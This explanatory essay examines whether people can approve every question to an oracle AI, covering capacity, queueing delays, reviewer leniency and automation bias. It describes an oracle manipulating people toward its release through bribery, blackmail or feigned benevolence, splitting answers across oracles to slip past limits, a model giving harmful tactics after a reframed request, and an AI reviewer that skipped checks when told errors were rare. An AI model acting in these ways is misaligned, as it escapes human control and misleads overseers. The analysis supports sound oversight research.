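# Human review of every question to a powerful AI: capacity, delay and competitive pressure

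## The proposal to have people approve every question

An oracle AI is an AI system designed or confined so that it only answers questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong. In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished the oracle from the "genie", an AI that carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", an AI that pursues its objectives in the world without waiting for commands. Grace (2014), in the reading notes *Superintelligence 15*, records Bostrom's remark that narrow oracles, such as pocket calculators, already exist.

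An oracle is attractive because people still decide what to do with its answers. Prior approval would add an earlier check, requiring a person or a committee to approve each question before anyone puts it to the AI. No developer has yet run a very capable AI this way. The leading models of 2026 are not strictly oracles, since they also act. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that work on their own for hours or days.

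The oracle idea still has serious backers. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the theory of a "Scientist AI" in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training rewards agreement with a fixed body of data and never the effects of an answer on the world, so they argue that the Predictor is very unlikely to develop aims of its own. A further layer of software decides whether to release each answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase exceeds a set threshold. The paper's safety argument expressly excludes cases where a person puts an honest Predictor to harmful use.

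### Why a question might need vetting

An oracle that works as intended can still help someone who means harm, and the wording of a question often does not show the asker's purpose. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an everyday example with Claude Opus 5.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. The model refused to suggest ways of making a coworker unhappy. When the user instead claimed to expect such treatment from a coworker and to want to recognise it, the model listed the tactics with samples of each, so a user who meant harm could get them by making the same claim.

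Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in one setting, cleverer advice cannot escape the problem. An attacker and a defender with limited computing power play a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The AI has unlimited computing power but cannot tell the two apart, so both can use its advice. In almost all such games, a player who knows the defender's best strategy can find the attacker's by solving a system of linear equations, which on standard assumptions is an easier kind of problem than solving the game from scratch. Advice that always equips the defender therefore equips the attacker too. Real requests are seldom pure conflicts, and the theorem covers only advice that is as helpful as possible in every game, so it does not rule out answers that help somewhat less and harm less. But a committee that reads only the text of a question will still meet cases like the coworker's,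 where it would have to know who is asking.

Other answers can be socially disruptive without anyone intending harm, because a forecast can change the thing it forecasts. In the toy market of 26 companies in Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), a company's profit after a forecast is published is 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made a profit of 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raises its profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 would come true. When an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely, the oracle partly determines the outcome, and Armstrong and O'Rourke count such questions among the worst to ask. A reviewer has a fair chance of spotting this hazard from the question alone.

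The AI itself may also be dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a question-answering system still needs goals, because picking a good answer out of all possible answers is a search for a narrow target. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that seeks release. They write that, using only its answers, it might feign benevolence, bribe or blackmail people, or give advice whose side effects eventually lead to its release.

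Vetting questions gives only weak protection against manipulative answers, because an innocent question can draw one. It can still limit the room for manipulation. In one of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs, the oracle must choose from a list of permitted answers, which can be as short as yes or no. Even then, reviewers cannot safely judge each exchange by itself. Suppose messages of up to five bits are harmless and a question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. Splitting the question between two oracles keeps each reply within the limit, but the two replies together may form a dangerous message. A committee that approved questions one at a time, without considering how they combine, could miss this danger.

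### The vetting rules of 2012

In *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on controlling an oracle AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) propose rules for the people who ask it questions. They suggest keeping questions narrow and specific, publishing the list in advance, and putting the questions to a vote. They also prefer questions whose answers people can check and whose effects people can reverse.

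Requiring narrow questions leaves less room for a manipulative answer. Publishing the questions lets outsiders object to any that would serve one group against another or upset a market. Putting questions to a vote lets opponents block them, and the larger the majority required, the fewer opponents are needed. If a committee had to be unanimous, one member could block a question. Armstrong and O'Rourke later arrived at a similar restriction on questions through the design of the machine. Their "counterfactual oracle" earns a reward only in rare episodes when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system compares the answer with what actually happened. This works only for questions precise enough for such a comparison, so "will this treatment work?" is usable only if somebody will actually test the treatment.

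The rules also take time to follow, especially those requiring publication and voting. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn that people work around bureaucracies, and they briefly mention the pressure that a race between developers would add. According to LessWrong's summary, they conclude overall that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act.

### Question, answer, user and release

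Approving questions is only one form of review. A reviewer can examine the question before the AI receives it, the answer before the user sees it, the user before they ask any questions, or the model before its developer releases it. The choice affects what the reviewer can know and how often they have to decide.

Two further games in the paper by Mattsson and colleagues show the difference between reviewing questions and reviewing answers. In one, the world is in one of four equally likely states. If the state is public knowledge, the defender is certain to win in two of them and the attacker in the other two. If an AI always announces the state, the defender wins half the time, no better than if the AI stayed silent. If it announces only the two states that favour the defender, the defender wins three-quarters of the time. The question, "what is the state?", is the same in all four cases,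 so a committee could follow the better policy only if it saw the answer.

In the other game, it is better to decide in advance whether the AI may answer. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the AI knows which and says so whenever that helps. It announces strength, because strength deters attack, so the attacker reads silence as weakness and launches a major attack. The defender's expected payoff falls from 2 without the AI to −3.5 with it. The loss would disappear if the AI could commit beforehand to revealing nothing, because the attacker could then infer nothing from its silence. A committee could supply that commitment by banning the question outright before anyone knows the answer. Having a reviewer read the answers and withhold some of them would not work, because the attacker could draw conclusions from each refusal.

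Most human review in 2026 concerns users and releases. In April, OpenAI added tiers to its programme for cybersecurity specialists. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets access. People who pass the strictest checks can use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Anthropic was giving its comparable model, Mythos Preview, to about 40 organisations. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* described the same approach, with the model going to cyberdefenders and life scientists who have passed a verification programme.

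Governments have concentrated on reviewing releases. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets the US government vet the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, but participation is voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the administration's later steps nonetheless amount to licensing, including the Commerce Department's export controls on Anthropic's Mythos, imposed on 12 June. Two weeks later, OpenAI initially released its GPT-5.6 models only to entities the government had vetted, so the review covered users as well as the release. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration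 had still not published its framework in mid-October, and according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), outsiders did not know which models it covered, among other things.

Software does most of the screening of questions and answers. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how this works for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier, a small program that sorts text into categories, scans every conversation for material on biological, chemical or cyber attacks. In the two models with heavier safeguards, a second classifier monitors the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through, and a separate reasoning model then allows or withholds it. A person is involved only in some cases, after a user's behaviour has triggered an automated review of their other conversations, and the outcome is a decision about the user's account. Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5,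 a model for general use, also act on sensitive requests automatically. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the company expected them to trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

The number of decisions required probably explains much of this pattern. A developer reviews a user once or occasionally, and a model once before release, whereas reviewing questions requires a decision every time someone asks one. Reviewing users and models takes less work, but it lets a vetted user ask a great many questions that no person has seen.

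### The argument from impracticality

The common objection to approving every question is that the practice could not last. As an argument it has four premises:

1. People will want to ask more questions than reviewers can examine.
2. Waiting for review destroys much of the value of the answers.
3. Rivals who do without review will gain on those who wait.
4. Reviewing only some of the questions is not real oversight.

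Therefore those in charge will either abandon the review of every question or let it become a formality.

Grace sketched the first three premises in 2014 while discussing AIs that wait for human consent. The need for consent might hold back the spread of such AIs, and it might make them prohibitively slow. Even if these drawbacks were small compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe, they might be too large for well-overseen AIs to compete with autonomous ones. The third premise also appears in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*: whoever can build an oracle must expect others to build one too and ask it stupid questions.

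The first three premises are empirical. The first compares how fast questions arrive with how fast people can review them, the second depends on how quickly particular answers lose their value, and the third is a prediction about how companies and states behave. The fourth is partly a matter of definition, because it depends on what counts as oversight. If oversight means review by people who have the information, time, competence and authority to find and stop a dangerous question, then whether partial review is enough is also largely empirical, because it depends on how many dangerous questions are not selected for review.

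The argument also assumes, without saying so, that nobody will limit the number of questions to what the reviewers can handle. That is a safe assumption for a product with paying customers. The 2012 rules, however, call for publishing a list of questions in advance and voting on it, which amounts to rationing. Rationing is not a defect if the oracle exists to settle a few momentous matters. One commenter in the online discussion *Safe questions to ask an Oracle?* took this view to an extreme, asking why questions that save only a few million lives would even matter if the oracle could reveal how to stop a hostile AI or build a friendly one.

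If a committee considers a dozen questions a year, the first premise is false by design, and the fourth does not apply because the committee examines every question. The second premise is much weaker when an answer will guide policy for decades, though it would apply again in an emergency. Only the third still largely holds, because a rival with an unreviewed oracle gains an advantage however few questions the careful party asks.

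Approving every question becomes much harder when a system is widely used. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to make forecasts, generate hypotheses and support scientific work, where each question tends to depend on the last answer and a pause interrupts the inquiry. They also want it to serve as a guardrail inside AI agents, estimating the risk of each action before the agent takes it. In that role, a program asks the questions, at software speed. Even one question from a person can lead to many queries inside the system, because the Predictor may work through a series of intermediate statements and assign a probability to each. Anyone writing a rule that people must approve "every question" would first have to decide whether it covers only the person's request or also the queries that follow from it. Grace drew a similar distinction between an AI that checks in once a day, where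 oversight is a small burden, and one whose overseer must understand every internal decision, where things "could get very slow".

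## How many questions a committee can review, and how long they wait

A committee can keep up with its questions only if the work they bring fits into the hours its members have. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each item takes at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific journals facing a surge of AI-written submissions, but the same arithmetic applies to questions put to an oracle.

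If a committee has five members who each have 30 hours a week for review, and every member spends an hour on every question, then C is 150 hours and L is five hours. The committee can therefore review at most 30 questions a week, or about 1,500 in a working year of 50 weeks. If one member handled each question alone, the same five people could review 150 a week. Requiring all five to be present reduces capacity further. If each member misses one day in ten, independently of the others, all five are present on only 59% of days.

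If 60 questions arrive each week, the committee has half the hours it needs. It can review only half the questions, spend half as long on each, or let a backlog build up. Reviewers tend to become more lenient when they are hurried.

### How much people ask the main AI services

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, the 30 questions the committee can review in a week would arrive in about a thousandth of a second. ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users at the time, each sending about 25 messages a week on average, so five people reviewing at full depth could just about keep up with one average user.

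Lighter review would still require millions of reviewers. If one reviewer spent one minute on each question, a billion questions a day would take 16.7 million hours of work, or about 2.8 million reviewers working six hours a day with no days off. For 2.5 billion questions a day, it would take 6.9 million reviewers.

OpenAI has apparently not updated its daily count. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, a vendor's regularly updated compilation, still lists 2.5 billion messages as the latest official figure. Usership has grown a great deal since that count. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported more than 1 billion users in August 2026, and in December DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, relaying a Bloomberg report, gave more than 1.2 billion weekly users. At 25 messages each a week, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion messages a day. The true figure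 may be higher, because people ask more as they get used to the service. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

A comparison with web search also suggests that the 2025 count is out of date. In an interview reported in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product, put its search-like queries at about 20% of Google's. Google handled about 14 billion searches a day in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. A fifth of that is about 2.8 billion a day, more than all of ChatGPT's daily messages in mid-2025.

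Other companies' software also sends requests to these models, and providers report that traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives about 22 billion tokens a minute, and OpenAI reported more than 15 billion a minute earlier in the year. If a question and its answer took 1,000 tokens together, Google's figure would mean about 32 billion exchanges a day. The real number may be much lower, because a program that sends long documents can use far more tokens on a single request.

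At these volumes, a committee could not review every question from a mass-use system in any useful depth before it was answered. An oracle project with a few dozen authorised users would start with far fewer questions, and would more likely run into difficulty as it grew.

### When demand keeps growing

A committee that starts with spare hours can still run out of them. Naito compares a workload, V × L, that grows by a fixed percentage each year with a review capacity that grows by a fixed number of hours, because an institution can hire and train only so many people at a time. However small the percentage, the workload always overtakes capacity eventually, because the amount added to the workload grows every year.

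If capacity stays constant, the workload reaches it after

ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

years, where g is the workload's annual growth rate and s is the ratio of capacity to the initial workload. Since s appears only inside a logarithm, even large additions to capacity buy little time. At 30% growth, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years. Permanently cutting the workload by 95% buys 11.4 years. Slowing the growth does more good, because the growth rate sits in the denominator: halving it from 30% to 15% nearly doubles the time left.

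Suppose the five-person committee at first receives 15 questions a week, half of what it can review. If the number of questions grows by 30% a year, the committee reaches its limit after 2.6 years. If its capacity also rises by three questions a week each year, it reaches its limit after 3.9 years. Adding a second committee of the same size instead would delay the original limit by another 2.6 years, but the next 2.6 years would take two more committees, and the 2.6 after that would take four. Capacity can keep up indefinitely only if the number of trained reviewers also grows by 30% a year.

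Naito also ran a simulation in which, each year, the number of submissions grew by 10% to 27%, the time each one needed grew by 10% to 40%, and capacity grew by 10% to 20% of its starting level. Although reviewers began with at least half their time free, the workload exceeded their capacity after a median of five years. When submissions grew by 50% to 100% a year, this happened within two years. Naito chose these ranges rather than estimating them, so the simulation gives no reason to expect such growth in any particular place. Naito also calls the capacity condition an uncalibrated hypothesis, which institutions would need to test against their own records of workload and errors.

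Naito also restricts the result to settings where anyone may submit, so that nothing ties the number of submissions to what reviewers can handle. The result does not cover doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis if the medical staff is fixed, because the hospital controls the caseload and the number of cases does not soar just because software can produce diagnoses easily. A closed oracle project is more like the hospital, because it decides who may ask and can set a quota.

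Barring newcomers does not entirely stop the number of questions from growing, since the people already admitted can use ordinary AI tools to write more. Naito cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models raised their output by 24% to 89%, depending on their field and background. Those were one-off increases, so they do not imply compound growth, but they did not require any newcomers.

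Naito expects quotas on submissions to make people pack more into each one, so that V stays constant while L rises. An oracle committee could refuse bundled questions, as the 2012 rule favouring narrow questions suggests, but askers would then need several narrow questions in place of one broad one and would use up their quotas sooner.

A committee can always avoid overload by admitting only as many questions as it can review. But if demand grows faster than capacity, the share it admits must keep shrinking. If the committee is exactly full today and demand grows by 30% a year while capacity stays the same, in ten years it will admit about 7% of the questions people want to ask.

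### Why questions wait even when there are hours to spare

A queue still forms even when the committee meets the capacity condition on average. Questions arrive at irregular times, so some come in while the committee is busy, and it cannot save idle hours from one day to use the next.

The standard result for the average wait is the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, from the mathematics of queues. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, write it as a product of three terms:

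W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × S

W is the average time between submitting a question and the start of its review, and S is the average length of a review. The first term measures congestion. It grows without limit as utilisation (ρ), the share of review capacity that incoming questions take up, approaches 1. The second term depends on how much review times vary. c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average, so c² is zero if every review takes equally long. The formula assumes that the committee reviews one question at a time, in order of arrival, and that questions arrive independently of each other at a steady average rate.

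For the five-person committee, S is one committee-hour, meaning an hour in which all five members work on the same question. The committee has 30 of these a week. If review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are shorter than average and a few are several times longer, then c² is 1, the middle term drops out, and the average wait is ρ/(1 − ρ) committee-hours. That is 4 committee-hours at 80% utilisation, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%.

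In six-hour working days, these waits are two-thirds of a day, just over three days and sixteen and a half days. The committee reviews 24 questions a week at 80% utilisation and 28.5 at 95%, so raising throughput by less than a fifth makes the average wait almost five times as long. Going to 99% adds about one more question a week and multiplies the wait by five again.

The table shows how the average wait, in committee-hours, changes with the spread of review times. The average review takes one hour in every column.

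| Questions a week | Utilisation | Every review takes exactly an hour | Exponential review times | Nine in ten take half an hour, one in ten takes 5.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 24 | 80% | 2 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 28.5 | 95% | 9.5 | 19 | 30.9 |
| 29.7 | 99% | 49.5 | 99 | 160.9 |

The last column shows why uneven review times lengthen a queue even when the average review time stays the same. One question in ten needs 5.5 hours, and these questions take up 55% of the committee's working time. A question that arrives while the committee is busy therefore has a 55% chance of arriving during a long review, with an average of 2.75 hours left. An oracle committee should expect a similar spread, because many questions will be routine while a few will need outside experts or a long argument about how someone could misuse the answer.

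The waits in the table are long-run averages. When a committee works close to full capacity, its queue builds up slowly. At 99% utilisation, a committee that starts with no backlog would take years to reach the average wait shown. A new committee could therefore take on too much work and not notice for some time.

Under Little's law, the average number of questions waiting equals their arrival rate multiplied by their average wait. If review times are exponentially distributed, about three questions are waiting on average at 80% utilisation, 18 at 95% and 98 at 99%.

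The committee can keep waits short only by leaving some of its time unused. For an average wait of one committee-hour, it would have to accept only 15 questions a week, half its capacity. An organisation that pays for five expert reviewers may find that hard to justify, especially when people want to ask more questions. Reviewing urgent questions first shortens the wait for those questions but lengthens it for the rest.

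### Meeting dates, returned questions and bursts

The formula assumes a committee that starts on a new question whenever it is free, but many committees meet on fixed dates. If meetings are a week apart, a question submitted at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for the next one, even if nothing else is on the agenda. With monthly meetings, the average is about 15 days. Adding reviewers cannot shorten this part of the wait, because it depends only on how often the committee meets.

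A committee that is careful to send back vaguely worded questions could overload itself. Suppose the five-person committee receives 24 new questions a week, and one review in ten ends with a request to reword the question, which then goes to the back of the queue. Each question needs 1.11 reviews on average, so utilisation rises from 80% to 89%. With exponential review times, the wait before each review doubles from 4 hours to 8. If one review in five ends this way, the 24 new questions generate 30 reviews a week, which takes up all of the committee's capacity, and the queue grows without limit.

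Questions may also arrive in bursts, before a deadline or after a surprising answer. Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation for this case, named after the mathematician John Kingman. It replaces the 1 in the formula's second term with a measure of how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, which equals 1 for purely random arrivals. If the measure is 3 and review times are exponential, every average wait doubles. The approximation works best when the committee is close to full capacity.

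Real bursts of demand can be large. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and Naito reports that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the 24 questions the committee receives each week rose by the same factor for four weeks, the committee would build up a backlog of about 140. Once demand returned to normal, it could review six extra questions a week, so clearing the backlog would take about 23 weeks.

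### Why busy reviewers check less

So far we have assumed that each question takes an hour on average, however long the queue. A committee under pressure may well spend less time on each one, and Bartolucci and Vivo show that this can happen even when reviewers weigh the trade-offs sensibly.

They model a team that either does each task by hand or has an AI draft it for a person to check. A committee would be in the same position if an AI system wrote a first assessment of each question for its members to check. The longer a reviewer checks a draft, the less likely they are to miss an error, though each extra minute helps less than the one before, and some errors may be missed however long the reviewer spends. A missed error can come back to the same team as a correction, a complaint or an audit.

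A team like this can become faster at the average task and still have a longer queue, an effect Bartolucci and Vivo call the variance wedge. In their example, a task takes one hour by hand, with little variation (c² is 0.10). With AI help, the check takes half an hour, but it misses errors in 15% of cases, which causes more work later. The average falls to 0.85 hours, while c² rises to 1.25 because a few tasks take very long. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula gives a wait of 0.55 hours for the manual team and 0.71 hours for the team with AI. AI help shortens the wait only when more than about 0.76 tasks arrive per hour. At that rate the manual team is so close to its limit that the 15% cut in average time outweighs the added variation.

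AI drafts can also help an overloaded committee keep up, within limits. With the same averages, a committee that can handle 30 questions a week by hand but receives 33 would have to use AI drafts for at least 61% of them to keep up. If it received 36, it would have 30.6 hours of work for 30 hours of capacity even if it used AI drafts for all of them. The calculation counts only the human time spent on checking and later repairs, so the speed at which the AI writes its drafts doesn't affect it.

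In the part of the model that bears most directly on oversight, reviewers choose how long to check each draft. They weigh the loss K if an error escapes against θ, the cost of holding up the rest of the queue for an hour. If a draft appears to contain an error with probability π, the reviewer picks the checking time r that minimises

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

where κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. The solution is to wave through any draft for which π is below θ/(κK). Above that threshold, checking time increases with the logarithm of π. When the team gets busier, an hour spent on one draft delays more work behind it, so θ rises. The threshold rises with it, and the drafts that are still above it get less time than they would have had before.

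Bartolucci and Vivo consider a case in which risky drafts become more common while tasks keep arriving at the same rate. Utilisation rises only from 50% to 62%, but the minimum chance of error at which the committee checks a draft rises from 11% to 33%. A draft with a 50% chance of error gets about 13 minutes of review, down from 46. Scrutiny therefore falls as errors become more common, long before the committee reaches full capacity.

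How far this carries over to an oracle depends on K. In the worked case, an escaped error is only as bad as keeping one task waiting for four hours. Approving a question that leads to a catastrophe would be far worse, and with a large enough K the threshold falls almost to zero. Reviewers would then examine nearly everything at length, and the pressure would result in longer waits. But K in the model is the loss that reviewers have in mind when they decide. If they hear complaints about delay every day and have never seen a dangerous question, they may act as though K were small.

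The model's numbers aren't based on data, and it covers only accidental errors. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an adversary who learns which cases receive little scrutiny can aim just below the threshold for closer review. Someone who wanted harmful help from an oracle would try to make the question look routine, as the user in the coworker example did.

### Would a few well-chosen questions be enough?

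The first premise of the argument from impracticality is that there will be more questions than reviewers can examine. This is plainly true for a mass-market service. A defender of prior approval can reply that mass-market traffic is the wrong comparison, because most of a powerful oracle's value comes from a few well-chosen questions.

Current use of AI gives the reply some support. OpenAI lists practical guidance, writing and seeking information as the most common uses of ChatGPT. People could take most such requests to a weaker system and keep the oracle for problems that nothing else can solve.

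How much a committee would lose by rationing its reviews depends on how much the questions differ in value. Suppose a project has 10,000 candidate questions, of which the second-best is worth half as much as the best, the third-best a third as much, and so on. The 1,500 questions that the committee can review in a year would then hold 81% of the total value if it picked the most valuable ones. If all the questions were equally valuable, any 1,500 would hold 15%. Nobody seems to have measured which case is closer to reality. The committee would also have to judge the questions' value in advance, which is easier for a policy decision than for scientific research, where an unpromising question sometimes turns out to matter most.

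But even a well-chosen question may lead to several more. "How can we cure this disease?" is hard to answer usefully in one step. A researcher would ask about a mechanism, use the answer to choose a target, ask about molecules that might bind to it, and go back when an experiment failed. Each question depends on the answer before it, so the researcher cannot submit them all at once, and the waits add up.

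Suppose an inquiry takes 40 questions, and the committee also serves other people. Each review takes an hour on average, so the 40 questions would be little more than a week's work for the committee if they could arrive together. If they must be asked in sequence and review times are exponential, waiting and review take a total of 200 committee working hours, or nearly seven weeks, at 80% utilisation. The total rises to about 27 weeks at 95% utilisation and more than two and a half years at 99%. A committee that met once a week and dealt with everything on its agenda would need 40 weeks.

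The researcher could try to save time by asking the committee to approve possible follow-up questions in advance. If each question has two possible answers, and each answer leads to a different next question, a ten-step inquiry has 1,023 possible questions, of which the researcher will ask ten. Reviewing them all would take the committee 34 weeks. Approving the general line of inquiry would be much quicker, but nobody would review the exact wording of most questions.

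A committee that serves only one inquiry at a time avoids most of the waiting. It can review each question as soon as the researcher has written it, so 40 questions take about 40 hours. A project with one overriding purpose could reasonably work this way, though the five experts would sit idle while the researcher thinks.

That arrangement still fails if an inquiry needs thousands of questions, and the usage of today's heaviest users suggests that some would. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company's top user uses about 100 billion tokens a month, according to Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026). That averages nearly 39,000 tokens a second. Even if every exchange took a million tokens, there would be 100,000 exchanges a month, compared with about 130 for the committee. Heavy users of current systems therefore work at a scale where people could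 not read the questions, let alone deliberate over them. But we cannot tell from a token count how many of those exchanges depended on earlier ones, or how many were worth having, so it cannot settle how much an oracle's users would lose by asking less.

Rationing therefore makes the premise false only when the questions are self-contained. When researchers use the oracle as a working tool, the premise holds even with very few users, unless the committee approves something larger than individual questions.

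## What makes a review more than a formality

A committee can review every question on time and still approve dangerous ones. Whether its review is more than a formality depends on what its members know, how long they have for each question, and what happens when they reject one.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if four conditions hold: the person has the power to change what happens, knows enough to recognise the risk and the action that would reduce it, is in control of their own conduct, and wants to reduce the risk. A reviewer has no real power if the stop button does nothing or the workplace routinely ignores their objections. Work so dull that an ordinary person cannot stay attentive takes away self-control,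 even from a reviewer with good intentions.

For an oracle committee, most of this comes down to things an outsider could check.

| Condition | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Information | Whether reviewers see who is asking, why, what the person has asked before and, where the danger lies in the answer, the answer itself |
| Time | Hours spent on each question, compared with how long a careful review of a similar question takes |
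| Competence | Whether someone on the committee knows the field well enough to recognise a misuse |
| Authority | Whether refusals stand when the asker or the management objects |
| Catch rate | The share of planted dangerous questions that the committee refuses under its normal workload |

The table leaves out reviewers' good intentions because nobody can inspect them directly. But a reviewer who has stopped caring will probably approve planted questions that a careful colleague would refuse.

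The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers certain sensitive uses and regulated products. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires these systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The design must also help people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26, which appears in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

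Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on the companies that provide AI systems, which leaves it poorly equipped to address automation bias caused by design and working context. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) these two articles will not apply to the sensitive uses until 2 December 2027, or to the regulated products until 2 August 2028. They would cover an oracle only if it counted as high-risk.

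Recent proposals deal with time more directly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that each organisation set a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation must slow the system down, pause less important work or add reviewers. The report also recommends tracking approvals per hour, time spent on each request, and how often reviewers override the system or catch planted errors.

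Naito would instead cap the total load admitted to review, estimating each submission's load from features a clerk could count, such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. Submissions over the cap would wait. Counting such features works better for long documents than for oracle questions, because a ten-word question can take experts days to assess. An oracle committee would do better to set its limit in hours of review.

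### Less time, more approvals

Bartolucci and Vivo's model predicts that reviewers check less as their queue grows. Some of the best evidence that this happens in practice comes from the US Patent Office. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners across more than a million applications that the office disposed of between 2002 and 2012. Each promotion to a higher pay grade cut an examiner's allotted time per application by roughly 10% to 15%, and between grades 7 and 14 it fell by about half. Over the same grades, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points, a relative increase of 15% to 28%.

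Experience does not seem to explain the increase. Examiners reach these promotions after different numbers of years, and some pay rises leave the hours unchanged, so Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effect of having less time from the effect of experience. Better applications probably don't explain it either, because supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field.

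Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions. They also issued fewer obviousness rejections, which take especially long to prepare. Inventors whose patents they granted were less likely to win protection from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar rules but spend more on each application. So the extra patents were probably weaker than the rest.

The errors went in one direction because of the default rule. An American examiner who cannot give reasons for a rejection must grant the patent, so running out of time favours the applicant. An oracle committee that had to justify every refusal would be biased towards approval in the same way. If it had to justify every approval instead, time pressure would lead to more refusals, which is safer as long as the committee can withstand the complaints from frustrated askers.

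Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on each application. A committee of five that spends an hour on each question uses five person-hours, so it should not assume it has time to spare.

### Reviewers who expect no errors

A committee that lets an AI system write the first assessment of each question can save time, but its members may then defer to the draft. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

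Good suggestions could account for part of that gap, since the comparison includes no unaided readings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did have an unaided baseline, and wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations from the AI do not reliably help. Oracle questions would often be hard to check, because the committee seldom learns what an asker does with an answer.

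A reviewer's beliefs about the error rate can matter as much as the draft under review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this on AI models, so the results are not direct evidence about people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short AI-written financial briefs with nine figures each and could look up the underlying company filings one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours.

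In one part of the experiment, 12 of 40 briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate of 30%, it made lookups in every review and no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine of the 12 wrong figures got through.

The model based its decision on the times given in its instructions. Looking up all nine figures took 27 minutes. At an error rate of 3%, the expected loss from skipping them was 18 minutes (3% of 10 hours), so not checking seemed to save time. At the true error rate, the expected loss was 180 minutes. A warning did not help much. In a third set of 40 reviews, Lijo again gave the 3% figure but told the model to treat such claims as unverified. In 26 of these reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

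An asker who could persuade an AI reviewer that dangerous questions are very rare might get it to stop checking, without having to disguise any question. A committee that used AI reviewers would therefore need to control what those reviewers learn about the askers' record.

### Rare dangers and planted questions

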